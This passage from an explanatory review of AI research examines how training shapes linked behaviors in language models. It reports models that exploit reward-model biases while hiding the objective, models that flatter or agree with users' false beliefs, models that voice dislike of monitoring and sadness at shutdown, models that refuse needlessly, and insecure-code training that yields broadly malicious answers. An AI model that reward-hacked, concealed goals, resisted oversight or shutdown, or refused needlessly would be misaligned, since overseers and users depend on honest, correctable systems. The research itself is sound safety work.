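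| Train on the first, measure a third behavior linked only to the second | 100% | 71% | 64% |

Prompting is the cheapest of these tests, and it worked for every character, although the rate ranged from 21% to 73% depending on the wording. A tester could look for links with a few system prompts before paying for fine-tuning.

The steering figures overstate the typical effect because they are the best results across all 32 layers and several strengths, with only ten replies at each setting. But the same search in a model not trained on the documents never produced the second behavior. The effect also remained when the overlap between the two vectors was removed, so the overlap can't fully explain the link.

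A symmetry test can miss a real link. The reverse training worked for two characters but failed completely for Ducky, even though the researchers had planted that link themselves. They suggest that the failure came from the training replies, which discouraged friendships in a grave, ordinary voice and so may have taught the model not to sound like a duck. Training on replies that moralize sternly could likewise suppress a fussy kind of nagging, even if one trait causes both the moralizing and the nagging.

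In the unlearning test, the researchers lowered the probability of replies showing the second behavior before training the model on the first. The model still learned the first behavior almost perfectly, and the second no longer appeared. This shows that a developer can suppress a known side effect, but the link between the two behaviors may still exist, hidden because the model had learned to avoid those answers to that kind of question.

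The last test added a second set of documents about a new character. For Ducky, these documents linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. After training on duck-like explanations alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of replies. A judge model checked all but one of the 8,098 documents used in these tests and found none that described the first and third behaviors together. The researchers read the remaining document themselves. A developer who searched the training data for documents combining duck talk and whisky would therefore find nothing to remove.

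### Trait, persona or learned association

A planted link like this could be a latent trait, a persona, or an association between two facts. Quanquer fits a trait best, because the documents give the alien one ambition, conquest, which explains its interest in quantum mechanics. No comparable disposition connects owls with acacias, yet that link worked at least as well in reverse. Two behaviors can evidently emerge together in a model without a psychologically plausible trait connecting them.

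On the persona reading, training a model to love owls makes it more like a character who loves owls, and the documents describe one who also loves acacias. The persona selection model predicts this. This reading explains why training on cats didn't work and why a system prompt did. The whisky result is harder to explain, because Ducky never recommends whisky. The model would have to merge Ducky with the second character because both dislike friendships. That is possible, since people also form ideas of a type of person from several examples. Asking the fine-tuned model for its name, or for other details found only in the documents, might show how much of a character came with the behavior.

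A simpler association could link owls to acacias, and acacias to the Korean city of Gumi, a love of which is the third behavior in that set. This easily explains the chains and matches the instructions for the documents, which describe a love of acacias as a "marker" of a love of Gumi. Most of the links in these experiments were stated outright or came with a motive, so two habits that merely appear in the same texts may be linked more weakly, or not at all.

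Whichever reading is right, the link determined what further training did to the model. It hadn't caused any behavior before then, because the model showed neither habit after training on the documents alone. Likewise, if fine-tuning Claude to nag also made it moralize, the two habits would be linked, but Claude's present nagging and moralizing could still have come from separate rewards. To find out whether they did, a developer would have to change the suspected source and train the model again.

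### Many quirks with one objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a larger case of deliberately trained behavior. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, attributed to a fictional Oxford study. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to replies that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on most of these biases and to hide why it did so.

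To a user, this model would seem to have dozens of unrelated quirks. It might add chocolate to a savory dish, write that July has 31.0 days, and end an answer about history with a reminder to vote. All these quirks served one objective, to get high scores from the reward model.

Four teams investigated the model, and three of them worked out the objective. Besides studying its activations and training data, they used prompts that took it out of its usual role. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these. The model revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when prompted to write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when prompted to continue a passage about an assistant whose strange behavior had a root cause.

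Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 46 of the biases and held out five to test for spillover. A model that had learned 46 separate habits would not be expected to act on the other five, even though it had been given text describing them. After preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two replies to the same prompt, it exploited the held-out biases more often too.

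Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, increased the trained quirks but reduced the held-out ones to below their original level. The researchers think that their filter let through some replies in which a held-out bias applied but the model hadn't acted on it, and that imitating these replies taught the model to ignore the bias. In preference training, both replies in a pair usually ignored the bias, so the pair didn't teach the model to favor or avoid it. If this is right, training on examples of nagging that conspicuously avoid moralizing could suppress the moralizing and hide a real common cause. The tester should therefore use prompts where moralizing would be out of place anyway.

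A second test used biases that the model had never read about. The researchers gave it several news articles. One mentioned a preference, such as for bullet points, and attributed it either to reward models or to another source, such as a mathematician. They then asked the model about an unrelated article. If the model's general objective is to satisfy reward models, it should adopt the preference more often when the article attributes it to them. Llama showed a small difference, within the margin of error. In a version built on Claude Haiku, training widened the gap by 11 percentage points. The evidence for a general objective is therefore better for Haiku than for Llama.

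After training to conceal the objective, the Llama model revealed almost nothing when questioned. The researchers then examined its activations with a sparse autoencoder. One feature was active when the model quoted a country's population, added needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged voting. It was also active on the documents about the biases. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a common mechanism, which is plausible, but they didn't remove the feature to see whether the quirks disappeared. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so it may have had other functions too.

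AI agents have also attempted this audit. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its features found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most important tools were feature analysis and a search of the training data by meaning.

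Anthropic published the log of one such investigation. By turn 30, the agent suspected that training had given the model a commercial bias. At turn 126, it searched the training data for the quirks and found the fictional Oxford study, which led it to the right source. But it continued for another 650 turns and came to the unwarranted conclusion that someone had fabricated training data across nearly every field of knowledge. Its reason was that the quirks also appeared in answers about beekeeping and sewing, which it thought no study of reward models would cover. However, a model that optimizes for its reward model's score could be expected to mention voting in an answer about sewing.

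The agent's final list attributes 139 behaviors to this cause, including some that many language models share, such as asking rhetorical questions and giving several examples when one would do. The agent also argued that the behaviors must come from the fabricated material because a system prompt could suppress them all, but a system prompt can suppress most habits, whatever their source. Someone who has found one real cause for Claude's nagging could make the same mistake and attribute every other annoying habit to that cause.

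Auditors should also practice on models whose odd behaviors don't share a large common cause. *AuditBench* (2026) provides versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or self-promotion. An auditor who attributed a dozen of a model's other habits to its planted behavior would probably be overreaching.

### Training for warmth and claims of consciousness

Training a model to show one behavior can unintentionally change others. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to reply more warmly. The models then made more factual errors and were more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

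The controls are the most useful part for testing a common cause. In a preprint of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. Training models on these replies raised their error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. Error rates for those versions ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so neither fine-tuning in general nor the topics of the conversations can explain the increase. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

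The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief and 6.8 points higher when the user stated none, so only about 4 points of the increase are extra agreement with the user. The study also doesn't show whether warmth leads a model to agree or whether a tendency to please users produces both. Training a model to accept false claims in a neutral tone, then measuring its warmth, would help distinguish these explanations.

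Training a model to claim consciousness seems to change other attitudes it expresses. In a 2026 study summarized by Ishikawa and colleagues, James Chua and others fine-tuned models on text in which a model claims to be conscious. The models began to express dislike of having their reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy, although none of this appeared in the training text. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. This fits the persona reading well, since conscious machines in fiction often have these attitudes.

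The experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues can't confirm that result, because their training questions asked directly about self-preservation and the fear of death. It does show that related behaviors don't always change together. Compared with the reversed models, all five models trained to express feelings answered correctly slightly more often when users volunteered an opinion. But when users asked "Are you sure?", the Gemma and Llama models changed their answers more often, while the three Qwen models showed no clear change.

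Hunter and colleagues provide closer support. Supervised fine-tuning on claims of sentience raised self-preservation in all three of their models, by 1.10 on average. No other harmless trait had such a large effect on a worrying one. However, training on harmless traits raised self-preservation more often than any other worrying trait, so some of the increase may be drift.

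## Removing a suspected cause from training

A training ablation tests a suspected cause of a model's habits by retraining the model without that dataset, reward or training stage and comparing the result with the original. Training a model to nag can show which other habits develop alongside nagging, but not where an existing model's habits came from.

### How to run a training ablation

Suppose a developer suspects that 5,000 conversations in which an assistant looks after tired and lonely users are causing a model's odd behaviors. The developer trains one version of the model on all the data, a second without those conversations, and a third without 5,000 unrelated examples. All three versions use the same starting model, rewards, settings and other data.

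The third version is necessary because a smaller training set changes a model somewhat, whatever is missing from it. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) uses the same control for image generators, removing an equal number of random examples and repeating the retraining. The effect of the suspected data is then

effect = rate without unrelated data − rate without suspected data.

If a model trained without the unrelated data nags in 18% of its replies and a second model, trained without the suspected data, nags in 6%, the effect is 12 percentage points. The unrelated examples should match the suspected ones in length and general subject. Otherwise the second model may nag less only because it has seen fewer long conversations about everyday life.

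Each version also needs to be trained with several random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples, so changing only the seed gives a slightly different model. Suppose the nagging rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. With three seeds per version, the margin of error for the effect is about ±6.8 points, and with five it is about ±4.4. Collecting more replies from each model won't reduce the variation between seeds.

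Editing the examples can be cleaner than deleting them. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, has released all its training data. Tülu 3 tends to end solutions to math problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples, including 93% of the answers to problems set out in two numbered parts. The researchers trained models on different mixtures of the original examples and copies with the phrase deleted. When no example contained the phrase, the model never used it, so the habit didn't come from pretraining. A developer could likewise delete "Please go to bed" from the training replies and keep everything else.

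Removing a reward makes the remaining rewards count for more, so the comparison model should be trained without an unrelated reward of equal weight.

### What the result means for several behaviors

If removing the suspected conversations from training makes nagging, pathologizing and moralizing all rarer, and removing unrelated conversations does not, the three behaviors share a training source. They may still have no common trait inside the model, because it could have learned three separate lessons from those conversations, as happened with the two lessons learned from the help-desk transcripts.

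A partial ablation can help distinguish these possibilities. The developer edits the nagging sentences out of the suspected conversations but leaves the moralizing ones in, then retrains the model. Suppose the original model nags in 20% of its replies and moralizes in 20%, and the retrained model nags in only 5%. If the retrained model still moralizes in 20%, the original learned the two behaviors separately. If it moralizes in only 12%, the original had learned to moralize partly from the nagging examples. That would be evidence of a link inside the model, though the link could be a persona or a learned association instead of a trait.

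A null result is harder to interpret because other data may teach the same thing. Suppose two datasets both contain nagging, and either is enough to establish the habit:

| Training data | Nagging rate |
|---|---|
| Both datasets | 20% |
| Without the first | 19% |
| Without the second | 19% |
| Without either | 3% |

If the developer removed the datasets one at a time, neither would appear to be a cause. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that such redundancy also makes it harder for methods that use less compute to identify the responsible data. Ten suspected datasets have 1,024 combinations, too many to train a model on each. A practical approach is to remove all ten first. If the habit disappears, the developer can put them back one at a time to see which ones are enough to restore it. If it remains, the source is somewhere else, perhaps in pretraining.

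### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search for the source of a habit in released models. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These figures show that something had changed but don't identify the cause, because a release changes many things at once. They also don't show how common the words were, since use of a very rare word can nearly triple and still be rare.

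The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. OpenAI argues that an internet fashion would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the comparison is still correlational. The prompt itself invites whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy games more often.

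OpenAI then examined the rewards, using its coding tool, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

This is stronger evidence because it holds the task fixed and identifies something that could have trained the habit. However, outputs with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and those may have raised the reward. OpenAI could have tested this easily by replacing "a little goblin" with "a little problem" in the same output and scoring it again. A lower score would show that mentioning the goblin itself raised the reward.

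The habit also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if they rose from 2% to 8% with the prompt, they might rise from 0.02% to 0.08% without it. OpenAI concludes that the style transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. This is plausible, but another reward that favored goblins with or without the prompt could produce the same pattern.

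Training on the model's own outputs may have strengthened the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favors playful replies, some of these mention goblins, the model then mentions goblins more often, and its outputs become examples for later fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", but their presence doesn't show how much they contributed to the habit. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports more firmly than OpenAI does that the loop spread the habit.

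The search also found "raccoon," "troll," "ogre" and "pigeon" used in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These words look like one habit, a taste for creature metaphors, and OpenAI says it unknowingly rewarded such metaphors. But when it compared outputs, it checked only for "goblin" and "gremlin." The reward may have favored all the creature words directly, or the model may have generalized from goblins to ogres.

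### What a clean ablation would have added

In response, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's Codex prompt. According to The Decoder, the instruction bars mentions of six named creatures and all other animals unless they are clearly relevant.

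GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after the Nerdy personality was retired. But if Nerdy users returned to the default style, mentions would fall by about two-thirds without any change to the model. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The habit therefore didn't require the Nerdy prompt, which fits a cause in training.

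OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, and it gives no goblin rate for a model trained after both changes. Even if the goblins disappeared from that model, nobody could tell which change was responsible. Four training runs would separate them:

| Nerdy reward | Creature examples in fine-tuning data | What the goblin rate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The starting point |
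| Removed | Kept | Whether old outputs sustain the habit alone |
| Kept | Filtered out | Whether the reward creates it afresh |
| Removed | Filtered out | Whether there is some other source |

Further runs would remove a different style reward, or an equal number of examples without creatures. This would be very expensive for a model like GPT-5.5, but a smaller model might be enough. Murray and colleagues found the same learned habits in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, though the habits varied in strength.

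A clean ablation could also have tested for a common cause. Filtering only goblins and gremlins out of the training data would show whether the model's mentions of trolls and ogres depended on them. OpenAI could also have measured overfamiliarity in every run, since complaints about it prompted the investigation. If removing the reward had reduced both the goblin mentions and the overfamiliarity, they would share a training source. The published evidence covers only the words, so the two habits may have had separate origins.

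### Tracing habits back to the data

Data attribution estimates how a model's behavior would change without a given training example, so that nobody has to retrain it thousands of times. Many methods use gradients, which measure how quickly a quantity changes as each parameter changes. Let B be a score for the behavior and L(z) the model's error on training example z. A small training step on z changes B by about

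−η ∇B · ∇L(z),

where η is the size of the step and ∇ marks a gradient. Examples with large positive values push the model toward the behavior.

This assumes that small steps add up to the effect of the whole training run, and that B measures the right behavior. The choice of B matters a great deal. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted a behavior with a hidden trigger and used gradients to look for the responsible examples. When B was the model's error on the whole response, a responsible example outranked another example 44.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for random ranking. When B was the margin between competing answers, the figure rose to 72.8%. For nagging, B should compare the likelihood of "go to bed" with that of a plain ending, because the likelihood of a whole reply also depends on its topic and style.

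To see whether two behaviors share a source, a tester can score how strongly each training example encourages each behavior and compare the lists. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) does this for several behaviors of a model that analyzes tables of data. If the examples that most encourage nagging also encourage moralizing, they are good candidates for an ablation. The ablation is still necessary, since *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which such scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. *DATE-LM* (2025) checks its rankings by removing the top ten examples for each fact and retraining.

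Murray and colleagues trace habits by matching descriptions instead of gradients. Their tool, TURF, uses a language model to describe each training prompt and reply in short phrases. Given an odd reply, it finds the 1,000 closest descriptions of training replies and counts which features their prompts share. Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. For that habit, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts in highly formal language. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

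### Separate habits that look like one character

The researchers call this problem "chunky post-training". Developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one thing, and a model also learns the accidental patterns in each chunk. Someone who used Tülu 3 for a week might take it for a conceited pedant. It denies well-known facts, refuses to discuss an ordinary phone, answers questions about language with code, and credits its own maker with other companies' models. But these habits have different cues and different sources:

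| Habit | Cue | Source in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested code | Formal vocabulary | A coding dataset with formal prompts |
| Saying that Ai2 made other companies' models | A question about who made a model | 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity |
| Refusing to discuss the iPhone 13 | The name of the phone | Several refusals to give its technical details |
| Denying real inventions | "When did … invent …?" | About 250 questions about false inventions |

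The last habit comes from training examples in which a user asks when James Watt invented the airplane and the assistant replies that he didn't. Tülu 3 also learned to deny true inventions, such as Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod. It apparently learned to respond this way to a bare question in a certain format, rather than to be contrary in general. A generally contrary model would be expected to deny more after contradicting someone, but Tülu 3 denied true inventions less often when the researchers put examples of such denials earlier in the conversation than when there was no earlier conversation.

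Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of rejecting correct sums, which Marks and colleagues also discuss, is just as sensitive to wording. Murray and colleagues asked it each version of a question 20 times. It answered no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" If the habit came from a quarrelsome character, the model should answer no to both.

The researchers also searched several models for prompts that elicit bad replies. For Haiku 4.5, all 75 prompts found in a search for needless refusals succeeded, compared with 12% in a search for coldly analytical replies to people in distress. For Gemini 3, the figures were 13% and 88%. These rates come from an automated search and don't measure how often the faults occur in ordinary use, but they give little reason to think that one insensitive disposition causes both.

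Training experiments confirmed the source of the models' habit of denying true inventions. The models did this less when the researchers removed examples of false inventions or added examples of true ones. They still rejected more than 90% of false inventions in runs with varying numbers of these examples, so the unwanted habit could decrease without the useful one disappearing.

But the habits weren't completely separate. The false inventions belong to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that train the model to question what users say. Removing the whole dataset lowered the general rate of denials, so the model had also learned a somewhat broader tendency to contradict people. Overbearing habits could similarly come from a weak shared tendency and a strong cue for each habit.

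Later training may not remove such habits. The researchers followed some of them through Tülu 3's preference training and reinforcement learning. The habits generally persisted, but they sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, in no clear pattern. An ablation that covers only the fine-tuning stage can therefore give a wrong estimate of how much a dataset affects the finished model.

### Filtering and its blind spot

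The invention experiment used filtering, which removes the individual examples that show a behavior. A developer can find these examples with a keyword search or a judge model, then repeat only the fine-tuning without them. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a way to avoid repeating all of pretraining, which is to change the data at an intermediate checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) and continue training from there. This can leave in place anything the model learned before the checkpoint.

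Filtering relies on a behavior being visible in the examples that teach it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced an exception. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the fine-tuned copy answered "owl" 25% of the time, compared with about 10% before fine-tuning. Searching the lists for owls would have found nothing to remove. Similarly, the outputs that OpenAI reused from a goblin-loving model may still pass on that preference after creature words are filtered out.

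### Suppressing one behavior during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the training examples but adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior. Training should then do little to change the model's general habits, because the instruction already explains the reply. After training, the developer tests the model without the instruction.

Adding an instruction to the training data can separate two behaviors that an ordinary ablation can't. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and added either an instruction to use Spanish or one to use capitals. Removing the dataset would have removed both habits, and removing half of it would have weakened both. The table gives the share of replies that showed only one of the two habits when a new system prompt asked the model to be concise.

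| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 0% |
| Use Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 96% |

So two behaviors with exactly the same training source responded differently to inoculation. But the result depended partly on the test prompt. Without the request to be concise, the 75% fell to 35%. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also reduced the use of capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

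Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) separated praise from agreement in another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Gemma 2B to praise users and confirm their correct solutions to math problems, which also made it accept wrong ones. When the training prompts asked for praise, the trained model praised users less but still accepted wrong solutions. This fits the steering experiments in which Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for praise and agreement.

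Other pairs were harder to separate. With GPT-4.1 mini, inoculating against brevity left most of the playfulness that the training data taught. Inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy. Wichers and colleagues offer a simple explanation. If the model learns to match its training data, then

change in trait = k × (level in the training data − level under the instruction before training),

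where k measures how well the lesson carries over once the instruction is gone. In their experiments it was usually close to 1.

Suppose a dataset scores 80 for nagging and 60 for moralizing on a 100-point scale, and the original model scores 10 on both. Ordinary training raises the model's scores by 70 and 50. Suppose also that telling the original model to nag makes it score 75 for nagging and 40 for moralizing. With k = 1, training with that instruction raises nagging by only 5 and moralizing by 20. Both increases are smaller because the instruction had already brought out both behaviors. This suggests that the original model links the two, but a tester could learn that by giving it the instruction without training it.

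Inoculation works only if the original model can show the behavior on request, and it may hide a habit instead of preventing it. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché, Tan and colleagues tested three inoculated models with other system prompts. The unwanted trait could return under prompts that denied it, such as "You do not write every response in ALL CAPS", or that merely shared a keyword with the training instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also reports bad behavior from inoculated models under harmless system prompts. Before concluding that moralizing survived without nagging, a tester should check that the nagging doesn't return under other system prompts.

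Developers can also use preventative steering, in which they add a steering vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then remove it afterward. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used this method against sycophancy and hallucination in three models. The steering also changed how the models refused requests, and the size of the change depended on the trait. A change in a second behavior may therefore be a side effect of the method.

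Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse by removing the directions for an unwanted concept during training, so the model has to learn from its examples without them. The finished model runs with no directions removed. If a developer removed an overprotectiveness direction while training on conversations with all three habits, and the model learned none of them, learning the habits would seem to depend on that direction. This assumes that the developer has found the right directions and that the model can't learn the same thing through others.

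Riché and colleagues compared concept ablation with several alternatives on nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits. They looked for up to five directions in each of three layers and used a judge model to pick the ones that matched the unwanted trait. In one test, they trained a model on 4,000 sycophantic replies written in capitals, with the aim of teaching it only the capitals. Concept ablation did not suppress the sycophancy. The model may have learned it through other directions, or the judge may have picked the wrong ones. So if all three overbearing habits survived this kind of training, they could still share a trait that the developer had failed to find.

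## Emergent misalignment: one narrow training set, many bad behaviors

Researchers have used training and steering to investigate emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it do many others. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a chat model they had trained to write insecure code also praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans. Because these behaviors have little in common except that they are bad, a single internal cause is plausible, but researchers could also easily mistake several causes for one.

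### Training on insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account of the experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant replies with flawed code and doesn't mention the flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy.

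The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had a judge model score the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Among other fine-tuned models, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

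Three control experiments produced no similar misalignment. Training on secure code showed that coding examples alone weren't responsible. Training a model to comply with harmful requests showed that a general loss of restraint wasn't enough either, and the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. The third control used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers concluded that the effect depends on the intent that the training examples imply. This fits the persona selection model, since someone who hides flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who writes flawed code to help a teacher.

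The third control doesn't work in every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code and, separately, on the educational version. The insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf also points out that the 20% figure for GPT-4o comes from selected questions. On 48 questions Betley's team had preregistered, the rate was 6%.

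Newer models may be less affected by this dataset. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on insecure code, and on average the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions. Training on incorrect financial advice with the same settings produced misaligned answers 18% of the time.

Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had not gone through post-training. The base model answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a web programming task. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers more often in this test than the chat version did. If one disposition causes the effect, it can therefore come from pretraining alone.

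### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for that disposition in the model's activations. They first tested whether training data other than insecure code had the same effect, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the corresponding correct answers did not.

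Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers had a similar effect. A reward is only a number, so the model couldn't have learned a malicious character by imitating another model's text. Its written reasoning sometimes included references to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy".

To find the internal changes, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the activations of GPT-4o's base version. They then took four steps:

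1. They ran the original and misaligned models on the same 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
2. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while keeping incoherent replies to 10% or less.
4. They subtracted these ten directions from the misaligned models, and read the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

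The most powerful feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts for a chatbot to play a character without rules. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The increase in the feature's activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, but this is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features.

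The feature's activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in the test. Misaligned answers appeared only when at least 25% of the health examples or 75% of the coding examples were bad.

Finally, the researchers reversed the misalignment by fine-tuning the insecure-code model for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. A few health answers would be unlikely to repair so many behaviors separately, so this supports a shared cause. But the health-trained model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the original coding habit had partly outlasted the broader misalignment.

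The speed of the reversal may be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an effect of reply length. Length could have affected OpenAI's experiment too, especially when the new examples were health advice instead of code.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features outside OpenAI's models. They compared four open-weight models before and after training on misaligned data. Features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and rule-breaking characters became stronger, while some features connected with safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and could return misaligned models to near their original rates.

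### A direction that transfers between models

If every misaligned model relies on the same variable, a direction found in one of them should have the same effect in the others. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and two co-authors tested this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to Wang and colleagues' summary, they found a direction by taking the difference between a misaligned model's mean activations on its misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction made the original model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Directions from models trained on different datasets were also very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8.

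The transfer is better evidence for a common cause than the cosine similarities, because it shows the direction affects models other than the one it came from. But Soligo's team also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, so a general direction may exist alongside more specific ones.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues that the directions converge only when the datasets have a similar format. Soligo's team used datasets of bad advice. Li and colleagues compared models trained on advice with models trained on code, including advice rewritten as code with the same content.

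| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

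A low cosine alone doesn't rule out a shared cause, but Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

This counts against a universal direction that can be found in any misaligned model. It is weaker evidence against a shared variable, because the insecure-code direction may be a poor measure of misalignment. For example, if the insecure-code model's misaligned answers contained more code than its aligned ones, the difference between them would partly be a direction for writing code. The test also covers only one pair of datasets and doesn't remove a random direction as a control.

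### Finding the directions before training

Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting activation directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any misaligned training. The model processed the same reply twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The words were identical, so the difference in activations reflected how the prompt had described the speaker. Nadaf extracted four directions in each of four domains, including coding, and found that the domains overlapped heavily.

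Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while at least 98% of its replies remained coherent.

Timing mattered a great deal, because removing the same directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of its misalignment. Either the trained model had other ways to produce the behavior, or removing the directions worked less well at that stage. If Nadaf had tested only finished models, the directions would have seemed much less important.

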